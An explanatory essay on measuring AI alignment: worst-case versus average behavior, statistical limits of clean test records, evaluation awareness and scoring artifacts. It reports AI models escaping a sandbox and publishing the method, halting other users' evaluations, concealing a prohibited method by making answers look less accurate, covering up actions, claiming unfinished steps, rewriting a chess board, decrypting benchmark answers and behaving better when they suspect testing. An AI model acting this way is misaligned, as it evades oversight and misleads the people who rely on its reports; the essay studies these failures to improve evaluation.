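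Resistance to attack is also only one part of alignment. In its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic looked separately for hidden goals, flattery of users, deceptive reasoning, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine safeguards or conceal abilities. A model can improve on one part of alignment without improving on the others. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. That model had the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic found it "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false when the harm seemed small.

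### Average and worst behavior in Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, Anthropic called the model "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior". Anthropic also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

Plenty of evidence supported the favorable verdict. In adversarial tests, people who tried to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and behaviors related to deception also fell by more than half. These results are less reassuring because the model sometimes suspected that it was being tested. One result was unfavorable. When outside testers started a conversation with invented turns in which the model was already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models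 to continue the sabotage.

The unfavorable verdict came mainly from rare incidents. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Another researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it stopped every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. An early version also obtained an answer by a prohibited method and then reasoned that its final submission should not look too accurate.

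Anthropic saw Mythos Preview attempt concealment in less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and try to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its own use of the model. Nearly all, including the most severe, involved early versions that came before some of the model's most effective training. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The worst behavior found is therefore much worse if the early versions count as the same model.

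Anthropic explains the two verdicts by saying that a more capable model can do more damage when it fails, is harder to oversee, and gets more freedom from its users. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose a company gives an older model 100,000 tasks. The model commits two reckless acts that each take an hour to repair, so the company loses two hours. The company then trusts a newer model with 500,000 tasks. This model commits only one reckless act per 100,000 tasks, but each takes ten hours to repair, so the company loses fifty hours. That is twenty-five times the loss, even though the newer model acts recklessly half as often per task.

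If the alignment score depends on how much harm the worst failure does, an increase in capability can lower it even when the model's tendency to misbehave has stayed the same or fallen. Anthropic attributed the risk from Mythos Preview mainly to its greater capabilities and new uses, rather than to any decline in alignment. A graph showing capability going up and worst-case alignment going down could therefore be showing the same increase in capability twice.

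The incidents also show how a short test can miss rare behavior. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the first early version's alignment in about a dozen ways before allowing wide internal use. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, during monitored use. Anthropic said this was partly because the automated tests could not easily imitate very long working sessions, and partly because such rare behaviors show up only in a large number of transcripts.

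### The change in Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic also rates the overall risk that misalignment in its models will cause catastrophic harm. In April it rated this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It still rated the risk very low in June, when it released Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). It raised the rating to "low" in August and kept it there in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

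A series of incidents in cybersecurity tests led to the increase, all with the models' cybersecurity safeguards deliberately switched off. They included three of the four break-ins that Anthropic examined in its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in those three, a misconfigured outside test environment had given the models internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident, in which it had intentionally given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic said that the new rating reflected its increased uncertainty, and that its existing arguments probably still supported a lower one.

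The different standards give quite different impressions of the April and September models.

| Standard | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical behavior | Best of Anthropic's models so far on almost every measure | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 |
| Rate of working around restrictions | Below 0.01% of monitored outputs | Below 0.01% of monitored outputs |
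| Example of a serious or notable incident | An early version escaped a sealed-off computer and published its method | It used a flaw in a sealed-off computer to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated low in severity |
| Overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Very low, but higher than before | Low |

Mythos 5.1 has the higher risk rating even though its own incident was milder. The rating went up because of incidents involving other Claude models, and because those incidents made Anthropic less sure of its methods. Mythos 5's rating went from "very low" to "low" in two months, though Anthropic did not claim that the model had changed.

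Whether a few incidents should change a rating depends on how much the developer learns from them. A developer that expects one failure in a million and finds five in five million has learned almost nothing. The cybersecurity incidents were more informative because the models were acting on real systems that Anthropic's ordinary tests had not covered. Someone about to give an agent the passwords to a company's computers could not reasonably ignore the rating, though someone choosing a model to draft letters could look at typical behavior instead.

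### The trouble with anecdotes

Striking incidents can also mislead. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without counting how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

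Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in AI research. According to one popular story, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

Their other main complaint is that many studies lack controls. These studies show only that a model sometimes falls short of perfect behavior, which any system with some randomness will do. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, so a bad move could count as cheating. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main finding about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.) In other studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs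 and also to shut down, then treat its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether models waver just as much between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If they do, the shutdown result seems alarming mostly because of the story around the test.

These criticisms weaken some claims more than others. A single well-documented case refutes the claim that a model never deceives anyone, and a study of simulated insider trading that Summerfield and colleagues discuss presented its one example as an existence proof. But an anecdote can't show how often a model deceives, or whether it would do so without encouragement. When a model is practically told to deceive, a deceptive reply mainly shows that it can. Some of the worst-case evidence about alignment is therefore evidence of a harmful capability, gathered under conditions that favor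 it.

Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the risk of scheming, and they say their criticisms don't apply to every paper. The Mythos Preview card avoids part of the problem because it gives rates along with the incidents, many of which come from real work. A useful control would be to measure how often human engineers with the same access take similar shortcuts.

### Irreversible harm and chosen inputs

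One reason to judge alignment by the worst case is that some failures can't be undone. The company can correct a misleading letter from the insurance model, but if an agent deletes the only copy of the claims records, good behavior for the rest of the year won't bring them back. Jones and colleagues likewise write that with high-stakes risks, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Despite Mythos Preview's excellent average behavior, Anthropic urged its partners not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

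An average is also reliable only if the inputs are sampled fairly, and attackers choose theirs to make the model fail. A success rate of 0.2% can understate the risk, because anyone who finds an attack that works can keep using it. An attacker can send one email with a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes, and every agent running the same model may have the same weakness. A thousand human clerks would be much less likely to all fall for the same trick. A model that deliberately misbehaved could also act well wherever it expected people to check, and its average score would then reveal very little about its behavior elsewhere.

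Rare failures deserve a lot of weight for these reasons, but not every failure that a determined search can find is equally important. Jones and colleagues point out that searching directly for bad behavior can turn up cases too rare to ever occur in practice, and can also miss real dangers by looking in the wrong place. Anthropic says its automated attackers have advantages that real ones usually lack, since they can practice on the exact scenarios and try hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

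These reasons also apply to capabilities, as KataGo's defeats show. If the insurance model miscalculates the payout whenever an invoice has a certain unusual layout, a fraudster who discovers the layout can use it in every claim, so the company should judge the model's arithmetic by its worst case too.

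## Scoring alignment by the absence of failures

Suppose the insurance company's testers hold 300 conversations with its model, read every one, and find nothing dishonest. They may then announce that the model showed no dishonesty in testing. They could have reached this result more easily with thirty conversations, and more easily still with three, even though it sounds like the strictest possible result because a single lie would have ruled it out. As when testers report the worst behavior they found, a shorter search tends to make the model look better.

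### The rule of three

A clean record can rule out lower failure rates when it covers more tests. If each conversation independently has a chance f of containing a failure, the chance that n conversations contain none is (1 − f)^n. If the insurance model were dishonest in 5% of conversations, the testers would have had about a one in five million chance of seeing 300 honest ones, so they can dismiss a rate that high. At a rate of 0.1%, they would have had a 74% chance, so their clean record is hardly evidence against a rate that low.

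Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and so

f ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300 conversations. The bound is only the highest rate that remains reasonably plausible after the tests, and the true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

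Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on how much people use the model. If the insurance model has 200,000 conversations a year, 60 of them would be dishonest at that rate. The testers would need three million clean conversations to bring the bound down to one in a million.

If one of the 300 conversations had been dishonest, the upper bound would have been about 1.6% instead of 1%. A newspaper would treat a model that lied once in testing as very different from one that never lied, although the two results are statistically fairly similar.

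### How far a clean record should change someone's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the rule of three to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who wrote the 1983 medical article "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Kaur uses the same elementary statistics to calculate how much a record without failures should change someone's opinion.

Suppose a regulator is unsure whether a model fails at some rate p or at half that rate. (Kaur chose half because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement.) A passed test is slightly more likely if the lower rate is correct, so each pass moves the odds slightly toward it. After n passes and no failures, the odds in favor of the lower rate have grown by a factor of

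[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n.

If p is 1%, 138 clean prompts double the odds in favor of the lower rate, so a regulator who started at even odds would become 67% confident in it. If p is 0.001%, doubling the odds takes 138,629 clean prompts. A cautious regulator will want more than a doubling. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing the riskier model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean prompts when p is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

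The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Kaur nevertheless disagrees with critics who consider such benchmarks almost worthless, arguing that a few hundred prompts are plenty to detect harms that occur about 1% of the time.

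A clean record can even be stronger evidence than an observed failure. The table below applies Kaur's formulas to 520 prompts. Each entry gives the factor by which the result should change the odds and the rate the result favors.

| Higher of the two rates (p) | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7, favoring the lower rate | 6.8, favoring the lower rate |
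| 0.2% | 1.7, favoring the lower rate | 1.2, favoring the higher rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3, favoring the lower rate | 1.5, favoring the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 1.003, favoring the lower rate | 2.0, favoring the higher rate |

In the top row, a single failure counts in the model's favor because it fits a 0.5% failure rate better than a 1% rate. In 520 prompts, we would expect between two and three failures at 0.5% and about five at 1%.

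The clean record is stronger evidence than the single failure when p is above about 0.13%, and weaker when p is below that. (For n prompts, the crossover is at about 0.69/n.) One failure can at most double the odds, because it is only twice as likely at the higher rate, but the weight of a clean record approaches zero as failures become rarer. For the rare, severe failures that most worry alignment researchers, one well-documented incident should therefore count for much more than a clean record of ordinary length. An incident that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is able to behave that way, while a clean record is almost no evidence about whether it can.

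### Where the arithmetic can mislead

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce hundreds of prompts by varying a few templates. If the insurance company's 300 conversations are 25 versions of each of twelve stories about burst pipes, a model that handles one version well will probably handle the rest. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per story and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 conversations count as about 88 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur regards this correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a record with no failures easier to get.

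Testers also have to be clear about what they are counting. In 2023, Anthropic reported that on four of 328 test prompts, its Claude 2 model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic did not publish how many of those scored as more harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so they would need the unpublished figure.

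The grader must stay the same too. A stricter grader counts more borderline answers as failures, so the failure rate rises and a clean record is harder to get and more informative. If a grader misses half of all failures, a clean record is easier to get, and 300 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 150 would with a grader who catches every failure.

The figure of 138 prompts also depends on one of the two failure rates being half the other. If the regulator were comparing rates of 1% and 0.1%, 77 clean prompts would double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

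A skilled tester who adapts to the model can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur gives an invented example of a testing campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe grow ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 ordinary clean prompts with p at 0.1%. But if the same campaign would also break 85% of safe models, its failure increases the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Reporting that an attack usually works is therefore not enough to show how much its failure means. Testers need to try it on a model they know to be unsafe and, ideally, on one they know to be safe. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory publishes such results. (A campaign also counts as one test, however many messages the tester sends, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.)

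For generalization, the most important assumption is that the tests resemble later use. Ten thousand clean conversations at the furniture shop put an upper bound of 0.03% on the model's rate of dishonesty there, but no bound on its rate with insurance customers, because all its failures could occur in situations that never arise when people buy sofas. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from users, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The comparison covered only ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

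### Failure rates and the number of failing inputs

Now suppose the tester knows exactly where the model will be used and can sample freely from that setting. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that some but not all claims then become testable.

A tester can estimate a model's average failure rate on inputs from a known source by random sampling, however the model works internally. About 10,000 questions are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the model has several uses, the tester generally needs a separate sample for each, and finding the failure rate in the worst one takes about as much testing as measuring them all. Overlap between the uses can reduce the work. For example, if a few of the furniture shop's customers attach long contracts to their questions, a tester can give those conversations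 extra weight to learn something about how the model would do in insurance, but reweighting can't help if no customer attaches one.

A claim that a model never fails concerns the number of failing inputs rather than the average. Suppose a company claims that its model can add any two whole numbers below 2^20, or about a million. Each number takes 20 bits (zeros and ones), so each question takes 40, and there are 2^40 possible questions, about 1.1 trillion. A tester may ask a billion of them, choosing each based on the answers so far, but may not look inside the model. The argument of Wu and colleagues implies that no method of choosing questions will let the tester estimate the number of wrong answers to within 136 with even two-thirds reliability.

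The proof works by hiding a block of failures. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two models to give the tester. One adds perfectly. The other gives wrong answers to 273 consecutive questions (in numerical order, starting at a random place) and is right everywhere else. A billion questions have slightly less than a one in four chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, the tester sees a billion correct answers from either model and must make the same estimate for both. An estimate of 136 or lower is at least 137 too low for the flawed model, and an estimate of 137 or higher is at least 137 too high for the perfect one. Over many coin tosses, the tester will be wrong in half of the cases where the questions miss the block. Those cases come up at least three-quarters of the time, so the tester is wrong at least three-eighths of the time, which is more than the one-third allowed. Choosing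 questions cleverly does not help, because the tester cannot learn where the block is from the flawed model's correct answers.

In general, T questions cannot guarantee the count to within M when

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(b − 2),

where b is the length of the input in bits. The result holds for any range of possible models that is rich enough to include one with a hidden block, and this is not much to ask. A program needs only two comparisons to check whether a question lies between the ends of the block. Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. They expect similar results for neural networks, including the kind behind language models, but do not prove them.

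The theorem does not apply to some narrower classes of model. Suppose the tester knows that a model only reports whether the number of ones in certain positions of its input is odd or even. If the model uses the wrong positions, it will be wrong on exactly half of all inputs, and twenty random questions will reveal the error in all but about one case in a million. Testers have no such assurance that a language model's failures will be spread evenly. The theorem covers only testing by question and answer, so it also does not apply to a tester who can look inside the model.

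The theorem limits what anyone can learn about the number of failures, but not about the failure rate. The flawed model in the proof is wrong on one question in about four billion, which is too rare to matter to someone asking it random sums. A billion random tests without a failure would still bound the failure rate at three in a billion, or about 3,300 of the 1.1 trillion questions. The hidden block matters if someone is looking for it, as an attacker would be, or if one failure would be a disaster. The number of failures is far more uncertain for real messages. A 125-character message takes up 1,000 bits, and a billion questions could not determine the number of failing messages of that size to within 10^290.

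The proof doesn't depend on what counts as a failure. The block could consist of wrong sums or lies to customers, so the theorem applies equally to claims of perfect capability and perfect alignment. Anyone who objects that no amount of testing can prove a model honest must also accept that no practical amount of testing can prove it can add. If we require a guarantee for alignment but only an average score for capability, every model will fall short on alignment, even a perfectly honest one.

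### Failures that came to light after a favorable check

The 24-hour check of an early version of Mythos Preview had good results but missed the model's most concerning behaviors. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was pursuing its own goals. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The check also revealed lesser problems, such as a tendency to claim steps it had not completed, but the reviewers recommended going ahead with internal use. Anthropic later concluded that the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of internal use, and that the time limit had encouraged them to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

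A longer check of the same kind would probably have missed the rarest behaviors too. Anthropic's monitoring later found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's main behavioral audit consists of 2,300 sessions in which another model puts the tested model into difficult situations. If cover-ups were as rare in the audit as in Claude Code, the chance of seeing even one would be at most 0.23%. The real chance was probably higher, because many of the situations deliberately invite misbehavior. The 24-hour check was still worth doing because it could have caught a model that misbehaved often. Anthropic also considered it worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

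Checking a large number of transcripts does not help if the failures are in the ones left out. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, and that set contained a fourth break-in. If all 141,000 transcripts had been clean, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about one in 47,000, but only for the transcripts included in the scan.

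### Tests that the model recognizes

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes, whether or not it says so, that someone is testing it. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If it makes the model more careful, its test results are no longer a fair sample of its behavior, no matter how many there are.

How much this weakens the evidence depends on which tests the model recognizes. Suppose the insurance model recognizes 29% of 10,000 tests, always behaves well in those, and fails none of the rest. The 7,100 tests it did not recognize still put an upper bound of about 0.04% on its failure rate, barely higher than before. But suppose only 200 of the tests offered a real temptation to cheat a customer, and the model recognized 190 of them. The other ten put an upper bound of 26% on how often it cheats when tempted.

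The 29% figure comes from Anthropic's main behavioral audit of Mythos Preview. Using a technique that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of the audit's conversations. These signs appeared in 7.6% of individual turns, and in most of those turns the model's visible text contained no hint of suspicion. In a sample of real programming sessions, only about 0.3% of turns contained such signs, so the model could to some extent tell the tests from ordinary work. Suspicion was especially common when the model faced a shutdown, had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes setting, or discovered wrongdoing, which are situations where a clean record would be most valuable. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these situations and elsewhere.

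Anthropic also tested the effect of this awareness more directly, by suppressing the internal patterns associated with it in an early version of the model. Misaligned behavior increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two of its predecessors did without suppression. Awareness therefore improved Mythos Preview's results somewhat, but does not account for its lead over the older models. This is reassuring, although the method may not suppress the awareness completely.

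Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that mentions of being tested were significantly more frequent in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. In November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlighted the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted any sign of suspicion, whether or not it affected what the model did. As cheema complains, Anthropic published little or nothing about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

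A small experiment suggests that the discount could be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous model, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). At these rates, someone who ran Fable 5.2 twenty times would have a 23% chance of seeing no shortcuts with the extra line and about a 0.02% chance without it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

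Developers sometimes decide that such results are not worth publishing. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail, murder or frame someone. The model's responses often included statements that it recognized the scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior in the tests to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

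Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) note in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* that such a model may try to pass the test, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the models were instructed that they were in a simulation, but they were connected to the internet. Part of the problem was that they treated a real situation as a test.

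In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. More clean runs of the same test would not settle the question, since both explanations predict clean runs.

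Test awareness can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was working on, a test of finding hard-to-find information, then found and decrypted the answers. This took considerable skill, but a correct answer obtained this way is no evidence that the model can find obscure facts on the web.

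## How the same test data can create or conceal a gap

Suppose the insurance model answered correctly in 99% of its conversations at the furniture shop and behaved acceptably in 99%. After the move to insurance, both rates fall to 90%. Capability and alignment have generalized equally well, so there is no generalization gap, but a report may still show a very large one.

### Equal falls, unequal scores

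A tester holds ten conversations about each question and marks every reply once for correctness and once for conduct. For now, this example assumes that the replies are independent and all questions are equally hard. The tester can then ask whether at least one of the ten replies was good enough, or whether all ten were.

| What the tester scores | Standard | Furniture shop | Insurance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
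| Correctness | At least one in ten | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| Conduct | All ten | 90.4% | 34.9% | 56 points |
| Correctness | All ten | 90.4% | 34.9% | 56 points |
| Conduct | At least one in ten | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

A tester who follows the usual practice will report the first two rows, and readers will conclude that the model kept its competence but lost its good conduct. The last two rows come from the same conversations and suggest the opposite.

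Some companies would have good reason to ask whether at least one reply in ten was acceptable. If the insurer generates ten replies to each customer and sends only one that a reliable filter has approved, one acceptable reply is enough. But if it lets the model pay claims automatically, every calculation needs to be correct.

The all-ten score is far more sensitive than the best-of-ten score to a decline from 99%. It loses a percentage point as soon as the rate of acceptable conduct per attempt falls to 98.9%, while the best-of-ten score loses a point only when the model's success rate per attempt falls to about 37%.

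Mixing the standards can also reverse a real difference. In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4%, each in its better scaffold. But comparing DeepSWE-preview's chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts (52.9%) with Devstral-2's chance of solving it all five times (49.1%) would put the weaker system ahead.

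### The effect of the number of attempts

The size of the apparent gap depends on k, the number of attempts each score covers. In the table below, the fall is always from 99% to 90%, and only k changes. The apparent gap is the fall in the conduct score minus the fall in the correctness score.

| k | At least one correct reply | All replies acceptable | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% → 90% | 99% → 90% | 0 |
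| 2 | 99.99% → 99% | 98% → 81% | 16 points |
| 5 | almost 100% → almost 100% | 95.1% → 59.0% | 36 points |
| 10 | almost 100% → almost 100% | 90.4% → 34.9% | 56 points |
| 25 | almost 100% → almost 100% | 77.8% → 7.2% | 71 points |
| 100 | almost 100% → almost 100% | 36.6% → almost 0 | 37 points |

With one attempt, "at least one" and "all" mean the same thing, so there is no gap. The gap is largest at 25 attempts. Beyond that it shrinks, because the model is so unlikely to get through a long series without a lapse, even at the furniture shop, that its conduct score can't fall much further. A tester could therefore get any of these gaps, from zero to 71 points, by changing only the number of attempts. A report of such a gap has to state that number, or readers can't tell what the gap means.

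That number differs from the number of times the tester ran the model. A tester can run a model ten times and still report the average for a single attempt, and usually should, because one run gives a noisy estimate. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, reliably detecting an improvement of two percentage points would typically take about nine runs of each agent. They recommend publishing the single-attempt average with the best-case and all-success figures.

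Readers can sometimes calculate the single-reply rate from the reported score. If all ten replies were acceptable 34.9% of the time, and the replies were independent, the rate for a single reply is the tenth root of 0.349, or 90%. A best-of-ten score of "almost 100%" is much less useful because very different single-reply rates can produce it. The model's rate of correct answers might still be 99%, in which case alignment has declined more than capability. Or it might have fallen to 60%, which would still give a best-of-ten score of 99.99%, and capability would have declined far more.

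So the calculation shows that this report could come from a model with a real gap in either direction, or with none. It does not show that real gaps are artifacts of scoring. If correctness had fallen from 99% to 97% per attempt and acceptable conduct from 99% to 80%, there would be a 17-point gap at k = 1, where the two standards give the same result. A mixed comparison at k = 10 would exaggerate that gap but get its direction right.

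### A hundredfold rise that a test misses

Scoring can also hide a decline in alignment. Suppose the model seriously misled one customer in 100,000 at the furniture shop and misleads one in 1,000 in insurance, while its rate of correct answers falls from 90% to 80%. An insurer with 200,000 conversations a year should expect about 200 seriously misled customers, compared with two at the old rate.

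The developer tests the model with 200 prompts in each setting, reporting the average score for capability and whether any violations occurred for alignment. The furniture test has a 99.8% chance of showing no violations, and the insurance test an 81.9% chance. The developer will therefore probably report that alignment held and capability fell. A standard statistical test would detect the fall in correct answers, from about 180 to about 160, roughly 80% of the time.

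Two hundred prompts are enough to detect the rise in wrong answers but not the rise in violations, because wrong answers were already common. Their rate only doubled, from 10% to 20%, but the test should contain about twenty more of them. Violations became a hundred times as frequent, but at 0.1% they are still too rare to appear in most tests of this size. By the rule of three, 200 prompts without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 1.5%, which is fifteen times the new rate. Even under the all-ten standard, which turned a nine-point fall into a 56-point one, the chance of ten acceptable replies would fall only from 99.99% to 99.0%.

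A larger test helps, up to a point.

| Prompts in each test | Chance of at least one violation, furniture shop | Chance of at least one violation, insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2% | 18.1% |
| 3,000 | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| 500,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

With 3,000 prompts, the developer will probably see no violations in the first setting and at least one in the second. With 500,000, both tests will almost certainly contain violations, so reporting only whether any occurred will hide the rise again. The developer can avoid this by publishing the counts, which should be about 5 and 500.

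### When a few prompts account for the failures

These calculations treat every prompt as equally risky, but real failures often cluster. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, for instance, the successful attacks on computer use all came from one scenario.

Two hypothetical models both misbehave in 1% of replies. The uniform model has a 1% chance of misbehaving on any prompt. The patchy model misbehaves half the time on one prompt in fifty and never on the others. A tester who picks prompts at random has the following chances of seeing at least one failure.

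| Test | Replies in total | Uniform model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, once each | 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 prompts, 20 times each | 200 | 86.6% | 18.3% |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 1,000 | almost 100% | 18.3% |
| 200 prompts, once each | 200 | 86.6% | 86.6% |

For the patchy model, the eighty extra attempts per prompt in the third row are wasted, because repetition can't produce a failure if none of the ten prompts is a dangerous one. Spreading 200 replies over 200 prompts works far better.

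Milletarì and Kundu give a formula that explains this. If a tester tries M randomly chosen prompts N times each, the variance of the average score is

v/M + w/(MN),

where v measures how much the chance of failure differs between prompts, and w is the average variance between attempts at the same prompt. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. For the uniform model, v is zero and w is 0.0099. For the patchy model, v is 0.0049 and w is 0.005. The square root of the variance is the standard error, a typical size for the error in the estimate. With 200 prompts tried once, it is 0.7 percentage points for either model. With ten prompts, the patchy model's standard error stays above 2.2 points however often the tester repeats them, which makes the test useless for estimating a failure rate of 1%.

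Once a tester has found a dangerous prompt, repeating it is still useful for learning whether the model fails half the time or the first failure was a fluke.

Clustering also changes the artificial gap from the start of this section. The next table uses the same fall from 99% to 90%, for both correctness and conduct, with ten attempts at each prompt. The rows differ only in how the failures are distributed.

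| Where the failures occur | At least one correct in ten | All ten acceptable | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all prompts | almost 100% → almost 100% | 90.4% → 34.9% | 56 points |
| In prompts that fail half the time | almost 100% → almost 100% | 98.0% → 80.0% | 18 points |
| In prompts that always fail | 99% → 90% | 99% → 90% | 0 |

In the last row, every prompt has a fixed outcome, so ten attempts give the same result as one and the choice of standard doesn't matter. The mismatch creates a gap only when the same prompt can produce different outcomes. The contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 on Thinkingbox suggests that most models fall between fixed outcomes and fully independent attempts, so the formulas for independent attempts will usually overstate the artificial gap.

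Results on unsolved mathematics come closer to the last row. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A program checked every proof. Outside the main test, they gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra repeated attempts at most of the conjectures. It settled one conjecture in six of six attempts, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three each. It also made 172 attempts on 56 others and settled none of them.

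That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. If the chance of success had been 7% per attempt for every conjecture, we would expect the model to have settled about thirteen different conjectures rather than five. The comparison is rough because the attempts varied in budget and set-up, but repeated attempts evidently produced fewer new solutions than the average success rate would suggest.

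### Selective reporting

So far the tester has published everything. Suppose a hundred teams each give a model one very hard insurance claim, and another hundred each tempt it once to lie to a customer. The model solves the claim 5% of the time and lies 5% of the time. If teams publish only striking results, readers will see about five reports of surprising ability and five of dishonesty. They may conclude that the model is brilliant and untrustworthy. With all two hundred results, they would see that it usually fails to solve the claim and usually tells the truth.

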